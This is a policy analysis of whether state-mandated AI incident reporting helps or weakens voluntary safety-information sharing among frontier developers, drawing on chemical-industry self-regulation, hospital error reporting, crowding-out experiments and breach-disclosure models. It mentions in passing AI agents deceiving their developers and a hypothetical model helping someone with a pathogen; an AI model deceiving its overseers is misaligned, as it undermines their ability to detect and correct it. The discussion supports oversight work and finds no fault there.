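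But legislators have not offered to hold off on stricter laws if companies share more. In September 2026, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois acts urged developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of AI development, with independent verification. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact to protect the public* (2026), they said they did not view the pact as a replacement for government action. If companies expect a stricter law no matter how well they share, the threat of one gives them no reason to share more.

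Companies can also respond to the threat of state rules by seeking federal ones. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill Anthropic has shown to members of Congress. The bill would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and it would override some state laws on incident reporting.

This part of the case is a better argument for a credible threat of regulation than for any particular reporting duty. A legislature can threaten to regulate without passing a law, and once it has passed a weak one, companies may reasonably think the threat of stricter rules has passed. The threat remains only where officials can tighten the rules later, as New York's new office can.

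### Responsible Care, a club without sanctions

American chemical companies ran a large self-regulation programme with almost no way of punishing members who did nothing. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion turned against the whole industry. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, its main trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme of six codes with more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it, but one of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check, and the association had never expelled anybody for falling short.

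King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested two predictions. Members should have improved faster than other chemical companies if peer pressure, new norms and the exchange of good practice were enough, and more slowly if companies joined to avoid scrutiny.

They took their data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants above a certain size have had to report their emissions since 1987. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year. Each plant's score was the difference between that estimate and what it released. The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

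Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members. From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that check depends on the companies that joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about saying the programme made members worse, and more confident that it did not make them better. Their models explain little of the variation in improvement, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

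The Forum's agreement resembles the early Responsible Care in that its published terms mention no minimum contribution and no sanction. But cutting pollution is expensive and helps rivals mainly through the industry's reputation, whereas a warning about a jailbreak is immediately useful to the company that receives it. The Forum is also much smaller, and King and Lenox note that in small groups one or two members may value the common good enough to bear most of its cost. Still, a company that joined the Forum to look responsible would have the same reason to do little once inside.

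Responsible Care is particularly useful to supporters of a duty because outsiders used compulsory data to expose the club's weakness, and the club appears to have responded by becoming stricter. King and Lenox could judge the programme only because a separate law made both members and non-members report their emissions. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that the industry resisted their findings at first, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in third-party checks and set up a system for disciplining and helping members that fell short. He is describing the influence of his own work, but the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) also quotes the industry's side saying that it had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. King reports that later research found signs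 of improvement among members.

The same history should also make supporters cautious. The reporting law was already in force when Responsible Care began, and for years afterwards members still did no better than other companies. Somebody had to analyse the data, publish an unflattering result and persuade the association to act. King and Lenox conclude that "informed outsiders" may have to administer the sanctions, and they suggest regulators, independent certifiers or the press. Outsiders could see emissions data for each plant, but incident reports under the state AI laws are confidential, so no independent researcher could use them to repeat the study on AI developers.

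### How little the present laws catch

A reporting duty can end free-riding only on the events it covers. Three of the four reportable events in the state laws require injury or worse, and Baker Botts notes that the incidents leading labs have recently disclosed caused neither widespread deaths nor damage above a billion dollars. A member could withhold every jailbreak, repelled break-in and worrying test result from the club for years without breaking any of the three laws. If a model did contribute to fifty deaths, rivals would probably learn of it from the news before the state received a report.

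Arnold and Llerena largely accept this. If companies report only massive damage or loss of life, they write, the law will give the government and the public no new information. They also think the definitions require the person filing to know too much. A company often cannot tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether an event points to greater risk, until somebody has investigated, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

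The objection goes a little too far, because deception by a model can be reportable even if it harms nobody, and rivals might otherwise never learn of it. This is the only kind of event that the current duty could plausibly make a silent member share. The Forum's warning about triggers also applies most directly here, and the two arguments lead to opposite predictions for 2027. If the duty works as a floor, members that have never written to the club about deceptive agents should start to do so. If the trigger makes companies cautious, messages about such agents should arrive later and contain less.

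### Lowering the threshold

Legislators can change what counts as reportable, and several proposals would do so. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill, introduced in June 2026, that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. These are among the most sensitive things the Forum's members have agreed to share. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill. In Congress, mandatory reporting remains a proposal, according to *United States* (Tam).

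Arnold and Llerena want reporting to cover at least model theft and loss of control, even when nobody has been hurt. More generally, they want reports of whatever would most change the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and security failures. They think the state laws could cover many more events without much burden, because the laws require only a short statement, and that legislators could keep the narrow definitions for disclosures that take more work. Agencies would adjust the list by regulation as they learned which events mattered.

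Short statements would still lack the detail members need to test their own models, but members could learn from them that there was an incident to ask about, if somebody passed the news on.

Lowering the threshold has drawbacks, including some for the club. With each new type of reportable event, more of the club's ordinary messages could trigger the reporting duty or create legal exposure. A broader duty may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal obligation to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. That would be worse for the club than free-riding, because a member that never finds a flaw has nothing to share even if it wants to.

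Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reporting by testing less. Similarly, OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Neither measure would guarantee that companies search carefully for problems, but both would make it harder to benefit from not searching.

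The protections that make a broad duty tolerable also make it less useful against free-riding. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, so that no company suffers for finding a problem early. But club members then cannot tell which of them withheld something. A regulator could compare the reports with the club's messages on their behalf, but it would have to read the messages, and the Forum expects members to write less if taking part exposes them to regulators.

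A very broad duty might also leave the club without a purpose. Lenox observes that when a government writes an industry's standards into law, it solves the free-rider problem but probably loses most of the efficiency that made self-regulation attractive. Developers who had to send the state every jailbreak in full technical detail could no longer free-ride, but they would have little left to exchange by choice. Rivals that now warn one another the same afternoon would have to wait for an agency to pass the warning on.

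## The case for running both and keeping them apart

Supporters of a third view think a country can have both mandatory reporting and candid voluntary sharing if each covers different events. The law would require companies to report serious harm, so that they answer for it. Companies would share less serious events in a protected setting, so that others can learn from them. Whether mandatory reporting weakens voluntary sharing then depends on which events fall under each and what information can pass between them.

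### Two systems for hospital errors

The best-known version of this view comes from American medicine. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) estimated that medical errors killed at least 44,000 and perhaps 98,000 hospital patients a year, and proposed two reporting systems.

The committee pictured errors as a triangle, with the few that kill or seriously injure someone at the tip and the many that do little or no harm below. Hospitals would have to report events at the tip to their state government in a standard format. The state would investigate, could impose penalties and would publish its findings. Hospitals and their staff would report the rest voluntarily and confidentially to other programmes, and Congress would keep those reports out of lawsuits. The committee wanted separate systems because it is hard for one system both to hold hospitals to account and to help them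 learn.

The committee also made a version of the floor argument, that mandatory reporting would oblige every hospital to spend something on safety, including those that would otherwise spend nothing. It noted that serious injuries suited mandatory reporting because they are "easy to identify and hard to conceal".

The Institute of Medicine reported that its committee members disagreed about secrecy. Some wanted to protect all reports, because fear of lawsuits discourages people from admitting errors. Others thought that the public had a right to know and that lawsuits were a legitimate way to hold people responsible. Their compromise followed the triangle, with no protection for reports of serious harm and strong protection for everything else. The boundary was therefore partly a result of this disagreement, and the committee had no experiment showing that neither system would weaken the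 other.

Hospital risk managers were most troubled by compulsory reporting in the government plan that followed, according to Relias Media's *Mandatory reporting proposal is scaring risk managers*. The Congressional Research Service's *Health Care Quality* describes later bills in Congress that would protect voluntary reports. Congress passed such a law in 2005 and left compulsory reporting to the states. By contrast, three states have so far made incident reporting compulsory for frontier AI, but none of their reporting laws protects what developers tell one another.

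### The argument applied to AI

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends combining mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting and "citizen" reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs, mainly to avoid missing incidents. According to the paper, voluntary reporting alone missed incidents in healthcare, while mandatory reporting alone would miss whatever falls outside the legal definitions. That gap matters for AI because people use systems in conditions that differ from the controlled ones in which developers train them. Dixon and Frase add that offering voluntary reporting may reduce resistance to mandatory reporting.

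This is a good reason to have several channels, but it does not show that companies stay frank in one channel when the law compels them to report through another. Dixon and Frase also propose sending the voluntary reports to a government agency or professional group, so their plan does not depend on rivals trusting one another.

Wei and Heim's (2025) reasoning in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* is closer to the Institute of Medicine's. They reviewed American reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability because the two goals often call for opposite designs. Few people would report to a voluntary system that sent their reports to an agency that could fine them. A government that wants both learning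 and accountability may therefore need several systems with one purpose each. In the industries Wei and Heim studied, regulators usually receive the compulsory reports, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run the systems for learning.

The nine cases don't support strictly separating reports by severity, however. Wei and Heim note that near misses and harmful events frequently go through the same system. They also chose industries with robust reporting regimes, so their review is better evidence of what established systems have in common than of whether separation made them work.

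### Six rules for the boundary

Hospital experts, AI researchers and the Forum's staff have between them suggested or used six rules for keeping the channels apart. Legislators could adopt any of them without the rest.

A severity threshold for mandatory reporting removes the trigger problem for events below it and limits paperwork. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so most of the lessons would stay in the voluntary channel. But companies have an incentive to classify their events as below the threshold. Some American states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies did not report thefts in which the thief also took the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The AI laws' test for deception by a model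 leaves companies similar room to avoid reporting.

People have less to fear when they send voluntary reports to a body that cannot punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, pays for a confidential reporting programme run by NASA because pilots were reluctant to report incidents to their regulator. But such a body cannot make anyone fix the problems reported to it. According to the Institute of Medicine, by 1999 the programme had been warning about problems with aircraft call signs throughout its 23-year history, and no agency had found a permanent solution. Companies may also still decline to take part. When the railway regulator copied the arrangement, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of 800 American railway companies joined. If AI developers share reports only with one another, they cannot fine each other, but they can use what they hear to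 compete.

Limits on how recipients may use information address that fear of competitors, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have accepted them. State officials face few such limits. If a law stopped an Attorney General from using a developer's own report as evidence against it, the developer could describe its failures more fully, but officials would have to prove the same facts some other way and might fail. Limits on members also have a drawback, because the nine uses that the Forum permits do not include alerting an authority. If a member learned from a rival's message that the rival had concealed an incident from the state, it would apparently have no permission to pass that on.

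Legal privilege for club material would keep members' messages out of court. Hospitals needed something similar in 1999, because state laws often protected their internal reviews of errors but might not protect the same material once a hospital sent it to anyone else. A club exists so that its members can send each other material. Removing names helps only partly, according to the Institute of Medicine. A court can still make the people who wrote or handled a report testify if the plaintiff can identify them, and plaintiffs can use anonymous reports of similar injuries to argue about what caused their own.

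Privilege deprives injured people of some of the best evidence. The committee answered that plaintiffs could still look for the facts elsewhere, and that privilege would only deny them a file created for another purpose. This answer is somewhat weaker for AI. An injured patient at least has a medical record, but people poisoned with a model's help would have almost no evidence of their own. Privilege for AI clubs would therefore be easier to defend if it covered only the messages and still let courts order developers to hand over their logs.

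Legislators could also provide that sharing with the club neither triggers a report nor replaces one. The first part would address the Forum's main worry, and the second would stop a company from arguing that it had already told the people who mattered. The drawback is that officials would lose their best evidence of late filing. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes an exchange with only part of this rule. It would collect AI incidents and near misses confidentially while respecting members' existing legal obligations. Members would still have to report, but a message to the exchange could be used as evidence that a report was late.

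Finally, the law can give credit for early disclosure by reducing or waiving penalties for companies that come forward quickly. In aviation, according to a comparison published by TinyFish (2026), the regulator waives fines for inadvertent violations reported to NASA within 10 days, except for crimes, accidents and repeat offenders. Such credit would help a developer that was unsure whether an event had to be reported, because it could file early without fearing a fine for what the report revealed. But some companies might then file every doubtful event and overload officials. The credit would also have little effect under the present state laws because the fines are so small. Companies would care more about protection from lawsuits or bad publicity, and no legislature can protect them from bad publicity.

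None of the six rules would help if compulsion changes why people share, as Cohen feared.

### Events that do not stay on one side

Using severity to divide mandatory from voluntary reporting works best if people know at once how serious an event is, as hospitals usually do when a patient dies. AI developers often will not know this right away.

Suppose that in the hypothetical pathogen case, six months after the company wrote to the club, investigators find that the customer corrected the errors in the model's answers and killed sixty people. The near miss has led to a reportable catastrophe, and the club's members hold frank messages about it. If privilege ends when harm appears, engineers cannot rely on it, because they cannot know when they write which near misses will lead to harm. If privilege continues, the victims' families cannot use the clearest account of how long the company missed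 the problem. Legislators could fix each message's privilege status when the engineer sends it, and require the company to file a separate report from its own records once it learns of the deaths. That seems the least bad answer, though the families still could not use the message.

Other events, such as an AI agent deceiving its developer, belong in both the mandatory and voluntary systems from the beginning. Hospitals had a similar overlap in the late 1990s, when some deaths fell under both state reporting requirements and a voluntary programme run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. The Commission was working with New York so that a report to the state would count for both. AI developers could not easily use one report for both systems, because the short statement required by the state would tell rivals too little. A company would have to write two accounts, and the clause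 on triggers would matter most for these events.

Protection can also shelter people who deserve punishment. A developer might tell the club that its monitoring had been broken for months, then keep selling the model without repairing it. Exclusions for deliberate and repeated violations, like aviation's, would in principle deal with this, but somebody has to decide whether a failure was honest. Members of a six-company club are badly placed to judge because they compete with the company and may want the same leniency later. An outside body could judge if it had access to the messages, but then members would have a reason to write less. Advocates of separate channels have not solved this problem, and expelling members for concealment would solve only part of it.

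### Where the three views part

The three views disagree on four questions that evidence could help to settle:

- Does a compelled minimum displace voluntary giving? People who fear crowding out expect companies to treat a filing as their whole contribution. Supporters of a duty expect companies to give more once they know that everybody must give something. Supporters of separate channels expect little change as long as the duty covers only serious events.
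- Do people stay candid under compulsion? Cohen expected self-protective reports from anyone the law forces to write them. Supporters of a duty would accept thinner accounts if they came from every company. Supporters of separate channels expect people to remain frank in the voluntary one, provided that nobody who hears them can punish them.
- Does protection hold up in law? The case for separate channels depends on this more than the other two do. If courts or regulators can obtain club messages despite a privilege, members have the same reason to hold back that the Forum describes.
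- Do rival companies behave as individual reporters do? Much of the evidence on candour comes from pilots, nurses and doctors, who may fear for their jobs but do not lose customers to the people who learn from their mistakes. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary programmes would transfer easily to AI, partly because competition may discourage developers from sharing. If they are right, a boundary that keeps pilots talking might not be enough for companies.

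## Whether a compelled minimum displaces voluntary contributions: models and experiments

Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether people give less voluntarily once the law requires them to give, mostly in the context of taxes and charities. Their best-known theoretical result is that, under certain conditions, people cut their voluntary contributions by exactly the amount the law takes, so the total does not change.

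### When compulsion changes nothing

A public good benefits everybody, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, modelled people who each decide alone how much to give to such a good. They found that a small shift of wealth among contributors leaves the total given unchanged. The same logic applies to a tax that pays for the good. A taxpayer who was already giving can offset the tax by giving that much less, and if everyone does so, total funding stays the same.

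As an invented example, suppose two developers maintain a joint library of tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models. Each has 30 hours of expert time a week to split between the library and its own projects. Each wants a balance of the two, so it tries to maximise the hours it keeps multiplied by the total hours both put into the library. If both put in 10 hours, each keeps 20, the library gets 20, and the product is 400. A developer that switched to 9 or 11 hours on its own would get only 399, so neither has a reason to change. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

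Then a law makes each developer put in 4 hours. Each has 26 hours left, and the library already has 8. Each does best by adding 6 more voluntarily, which brings the library back to 20. The law has only made 4 of each developer's 10 voluntary hours compulsory.

The result no longer holds if the law requires more than developers were already giving. If each of the two must contribute 12 hours, neither can go below that, and the library grows to 24 hours.

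It also fails when a developer was giving nothing, which is the case that supporters of a reporting duty care about. Suppose the second developer has no interest in the library and gives it no time, so the first gives 15 hours alone. If the law requires 4 hours from each, the first voluntarily adds 9 more, and the library grows from 15 hours to 17. The free-rider's 4 hours add only 2 to the total because the first developer cuts its own work from 15 hours to 13. Supporters might still call that a success, since the burden is fairer. But on this theory, a compelled minimum raises the total by less than the amount free-riders are made to give.

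Neutrality also requires compulsory and voluntary contributions to be the same thing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods*, a set of lecture notes on the 1986 model, defines the level of the good as the sum of the government's contribution and all private ones. Reports to the state and messages within the club do not add up in this way. A company's short statement to the state adds nothing to the information its rivals draw on, so the company has no compelled contribution to offset by sharing less. Under the theory, the present state laws should therefore displace little of the club's exchange. Displacement would be greater if states passed detailed reports on to other developers, because those reports would then replace some of what members now tell one another.

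Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, raised the different objection that people may enjoy the act of giving, a feeling economists call a warm glow. Paying a tax does not produce this feeling, so people will not cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax. He also pointed out that in the pure theory the share of people who give shrinks to zero as the population grows, so the theory explains giving to the American Red Cross poorly. This second objection hardly applies to a group of six.

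### A compulsory minimum in the laboratory

Andreoni tested the theory on 108 economics undergraduates in groups of three. In each round, every student received seven tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. A printed table showed the payoffs, which Andreoni had set so that self-interested players would each put in three tokens and earn 61 cents. If all three put in six, each would earn $1.09, but a student who put in nothing while the other two put in six would earn $2.10.

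In some groups, students chose freely how many tokens to contribute. In others, each student had to contribute two tokens and could add up to five more. A self-interested player would still contribute three tokens in total, so if compulsion completely displaced voluntary giving, students in these groups would add only one token each. Everyone played 20 rounds, with new partners after every four. They could not talk and never learned who their partners were.

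Students in the free groups contributed 2.78 tokens each on average. Students in the compelled groups contributed 3.35, of which 2 were compulsory and 1.35 voluntary. The compelled minimum therefore displaced 1.43 tokens of voluntary giving, or 71.5% of the 2 tokens required. In the final round with each set of partners, the displacement averaged 84%.

The closest match to a reporting duty was a variant Andreoni added to check whether the layout of the payoff table had affected the results. He gave 18 students a table like the one the free groups used and told them they must put in at least two tokens. They put in an average of 3.35 tokens, the same as the other compelled groups.

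The minimum ruled out contributions of zero or one token, which made up about a sixth of the choices in the free groups. Raising only those choices to two would have lifted the average by about 0.25 tokens, less than half of the 0.57-token increase in the compelled groups. The rest of the increase came from students who gave more than they had to. Compelled students put in four or more tokens 39% of the time, compared with 26% for the free groups.

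Andreoni suggested that the minimum makes generosity safer by limiting how far others can take advantage of a generous player. The economist Vernon Smith proposed to him an explanation that needs no warm glow, in which people are willing to cooperate but protect themselves against being the sucker. Andreoni says he has no direct evidence of motives. Either explanation would support the case for a floor, since a member that shares would know that everybody else has given at least something. But the experiment also supports the opposite case, because most of what the rule compelled replaced what students would have given anyway.

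Later experiments were less favorable to a compelled minimum. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, from McMaster University, reports a game with two levels of compulsory giving, a wider range of choices and new partners in every round. The experimenters could reject the hypothesis that compulsion completely displaced voluntary giving in only one of three comparisons, the one closest to Andreoni's design. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete displacement when the experimenters imposed the contribution.

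Studies of real charities give a wider range. Andreoni cites three estimates from the 1970s and 1980s in which government funding displaced between 5% and 28% of private giving. He thinks the laboratory figure is higher because his design removed sympathy, peer pressure and commitment to a cause. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne later followed more than 8,000 charities and estimated the displacement at about 72%, mostly because the charities cut back their fund-raising after receiving a government grant.

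A sharing club could suffer in the same way. Staff at the Frontier Model Forum presumably have to remind busy safety teams to write up what they find. If the staff came to think that state offices were collecting the important incidents, they might send fewer reminders, and members would then share less even though they were just as willing to. The Forum could avoid this by continuing to remind them.

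### What students playing for small sums can show

Andreoni assigned students to conditions at random, so he could attribute the difference between the groups to the compulsory minimum. Studies of real companies lack this advantage, and nobody can assign half of the AI developers at random to a reporting law. The usual complaint about such experiments is that the stakes are low, and Andreoni's students earned $13.36 on average for an hour and forty minutes.

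The percentages are much harder to apply to AI developers than the direction of the effect. At a developer, engineers, lawyers and executives all have a say in what to share, and they may disagree. The members of a club know one another, expect to deal with one another for years and can ask a silent member what it has been doing, which probably makes them more cooperative than three anonymous students. Players in the games also couldn't be sued for what they put into the pot, so the results don't show how legal exposure would change the effect.

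These games also measure only how much people contribute, not how candid they are, because a token, unlike a report, cannot be late or leave out embarrassing details. If a member sent the club ten vague messages instead of ten frank ones, a game of this kind would record no change. The compulsory and voluntary tokens also went into the same pot and were worth the same to everyone. The theory predicts the most displacement under that condition, which does not hold for state reports and club messages.

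### Control as a sign of distrust

Other experiments bear on Cohen's worry that compulsion changes why people speak up. In Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), people played a game in pairs. One player, the agent, chose how much to do for the other, the principal, who could first impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed one, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. The effect on the principal's earnings was mixed, because a minimum forces more out of the least willing agents but discourages others.

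Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, ran the experiment three more times with 364 students, using the low and medium minimums. Their results largely conflicted with the original results, and the hidden costs they did find were mostly small.

Kosfeld and Falk's experiment also differs from a sharing club in who imposes the minimum. Their principal restricts one particular person and then benefits from that person's effort. A reporting law binds every large developer, and the rivals who benefit from a member's messages did not impose it. When other experimenters made the minimum bind both players, it no longer reduced voluntary effort. An engineer who resents the law has little reason to take it out on her counterparts at other companies. The experiments therefore give only weak support to the idea that a general duty would damage relations within the club.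 However, Cohen was concerned about professional pride as well as distrust, and no game of this kind tests the effect on pride.

### Rival firms that share security information

Players in these games lose only the tokens they contribute, but a company that admits a security failure can also lose customers. Some economic models of cybersecurity include this loss, and *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) reviews several of them.

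Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn published one of the earliest models of firms sharing security information in 2003. In their model, information from another firm makes a firm's own security spending more effective, so firms that share can spend less. This saves money, but it also tempts each firm to rely on the other's efforts, and both may spend too little. Similarly, AI developers in a sharing club could exchange information well and still end up with smaller testing teams, because each expects to hear about problems from the others.

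Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They modelled two firms with competing products that each choose how much to spend on security and what fraction of their security information to share, and then set prices. If one firm reports repeated breaches through a certain kind of firewall, the other can avoid buying it. Sharing also makes customers more confident in the whole industry, so both firms sell more.

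In this model, a firm that shares information bears a leakage cost. Gal-Or and Ghose assumed that this cost rises with the amount the firm shares and falls with the amount its rival shares. They had real cases in mind. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, claiming that CERT had passed the company's findings to third parties, including potential competitors.

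They found that when one firm shares more, the other wants to share more too. Sharing was also more valuable in more competitive industries, the reverse of what Wei and Heim feared for AI. This is partly because sharing softens price competition between the firms in the model, which could raise antitrust concerns.

The leakage assumption matches what supporters of a reporting duty expect, which is that an admission harms a developer less once every developer has to make one. But this holds only if the relevant audience can see the other developers' admissions. The state reports are confidential, so a developer that tells the club about a failure cannot point to its rivals' filings to show that it is no worse. The model also depends on the assumption that better security increases demand for both firms' products.

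In a model by Liu, Ji and Mookerjee, which Laube and Böhme also describe, firms have a natural incentive to share when their information assets complement each other, and do not share when the assets are substitutes. This is a reason for pessimism about AI developers, because frontier models look like substitutes to somebody who wants help with a pathogen and needs only one model to answer. A developer that helps its rivals close a gap in their safeguards may send that person to its own model next. The industry's shared interest in avoiding a disaster favors sharing, but nobody has measured which consideration weighs more with developers.

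### Audits and penalties

Laube and Böhme model when firms will obey a duty to report security breaches to an authority. A firm that reports a breach incurs a disclosure cost, which includes bad publicity and paperwork. A firm that conceals one incurs that cost only if an audit finds the breach, and then it also pays a penalty. If the disclosure cost is q, the penalty is S and the chance of an audit is a, concealing costs a × (q + S) on average and reporting costs q. Firms therefore report only if a is at least q ÷ (q + S). Without audits, a firm with a positive disclosure cost conceals the breach however large the penalty is.

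Some invented figures show how this applies to the AI laws. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost business and staff time. Under California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the developer would report only if the chance of discovery were at least 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation would lower this to 77%. The European Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so a developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million, and a 3% chance of discovery would be enough.

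Suppose strict confidentiality cuts the cost of reporting from $10 million to $1 million. The chance of discovery needed for California's fine to make reporting worthwhile then falls from 91% to 50%, a larger drop than New York gets from tripling the fine. Even legislators who care about compliance but not the club therefore have a reason to keep reports confidential. In practice, an incident that killed people would probably be discovered through police, journalists or employees, so the weak penalties matter most for incidents in which a model deceives its developer and nobody outside notices.

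Laube and Böhme were concerned about the number of audits. If the disclosure cost equals the penalty, the regulator has to audit half of all firms, which they calculated would mean more than 40,000 audits for the 80,000 German firms with over 50 employees. This is less of a problem in frontier AI, where a regulator could audit every large developer.

An auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the firm hid it or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assumed that firms' detection systems miss a fifth of breaches, so a heavy penalty also falls on honest firms. In a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), they found that firms required to report breaches spend too much on detecting them and too little on preventing them.

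The American AI laws create the opposite incentive. They excuse ignorance, so a developer that never looks at its logs has little to report. The warning by Kolt and colleagues about less rigorous testing applies most strongly here. A law that punishes ignorance makes companies look harder, but it also punishes some honest ones.

Laube and Böhme conclude that a reporting duty benefits society most when a breach at one firm easily spreads to others, disclosure costs little, firms detect most breaches, and the authority is good at passing on what it learns. They add that nobody has good evidence on how well authorities share information. AI developers probably meet the first condition, since one jailbreak may work on several models. The state laws meet the last condition poorly, because their summaries appear only once a year.

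### Stronger enforcement and quieter volunteers

None of these security models covers whether a stricter duty reduces what firms disclose by choice. *Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) models this for companies and their investors. A company whose value falls below a certain level must say so, and a company above it may disclose its value or keep quiet. Some companies have no reliable information to give. Investors cannot tell why a company is silent, so they price all silent companies at their average value.

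To illustrate the effect of enforcement, suppose the law requires any company worth less than 30 to disclose its value. Four companies are silent. Two, worth 10 and 20, are breaking the law, and two, worth 50 and 80, have nothing reliable to publish. Investors price each silent company at the average, 40. Three other companies, worth 42, 45 and 48, publish their values to avoid being priced at 40.

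Then the regulator tightens enforcement, and the companies worth 10 and 20 disclose. The two that remain silent are worth 65 on average, so the three volunteers do better by joining them. This lowers the silent group's average to 53, which is still more than any of the three would get by publishing. Two companies now comply where none did before, but the three volunteers have stopped disclosing, so the total falls from three to two. Investors are nevertheless better informed, because the gaps between prices and true values now total 54, down from 100.

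Franke and Simons reach the same results in general form. Stronger enforcement makes silent companies look better, so companies that spoke up to distinguish themselves from worse ones lose their reason to do so. An AI developer that publishes frank accounts of its failures to show that it is more careful than its rivals could stop for this reason. The mechanism applies less to a private message about a jailbreak, which a member sends mainly in the hope of receiving similar messages. Franke and Simons's model also suggests that the number of disclosures is not all that matters. In the example, the crackdown led three companies to stop volunteering information, but it also led the two companies that investors most needed to hear about to come forward.

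### A member's decision, worked through

A single inequality can combine most of these considerations. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated its terms for AI developers. A member of the club has had a near miss and must decide whether to tell the others. It shares if

p(B − f) ≥ k + s + e.

On the left, B is the value of the information the member gets from the club, and f is the value of the part it would get anyway from official reports. B − f is therefore what the member would lose if the club shut it out, and p is the chance that withholding leads to that. The terms on the right are the drawbacks of sharing, where k is the work of preparing the report, s is the damage to the member's reputation from being the one who admits a failure, and e is legal exposure.

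| Case | p | B | f | k | s | e | p(B − f) | k + s + e | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 0.4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 3 | Withholds |
| Duty with legal protection | 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Shares |
| Duty without legal protection | 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withholds |
| Duty with full publication | 0.8 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | Withholds |

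The second case assumes that a duty works as its supporters hope. Official figures make withholding easier to notice, so p doubles. Everyone has had to admit something, so s falls to zero. The member now shares, and would keep sharing unless its legal exposure rose above 3.

In the last two cases, the member withholds for different reasons. Without legal protection, the duty makes the member more likely to lose its place in the club if it withholds, but the lawsuits it fears would cost more than the place is worth. With full publication, the member does not fear lawsuits, but it can read nearly everything in the official reports and would lose little if it were excluded. At these values it stops sharing once f rises above 4.75.

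The second case assumes a law more favorable to sharing than any present state law. Near misses usually fall below the state laws' reporting thresholds, so a company that admits one is still alone in doing so, and s stays at 2. The annual summaries do not count near misses, so they hardly raise p, and f stays close to zero. Most of what the club exists to share therefore still falls under the first case, and the law gives members no new reason to share it.

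A badly drafted duty can stop members that already share from doing so. Suppose a member's engineers feel a professional obligation to warn others, which adds 1 to the left-hand side. Without any law, the left side is 2.4 + 1 = 3.4, which exceeds the cost of 3, so the member shares. If a new law adds 1 to the member's legal exposure and changes nothing else, the cost rises to 4 and the member stops sharing. If the law instead leaves exposure unchanged but hands incidents to the legal department, and the engineers' sense of obligation disappears as a result, the left side falls to 2.4 and the member also stops. With these numbers, either change ends sharing by willing members and has no effect on unwilling ones.

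Legal protection could in principle make up for the lost sense of obligation, though in the second case the comparison favors sharing by 4 to 1 even without it. But the inequality covers only whether a member sends the club an account, not how much the account discloses. A member that writes mainly to keep its place has reason to send the least that the others will accept, and they cannot easily tell whether a short account is complete.

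## Whether candour survives compulsory reporting: aviation

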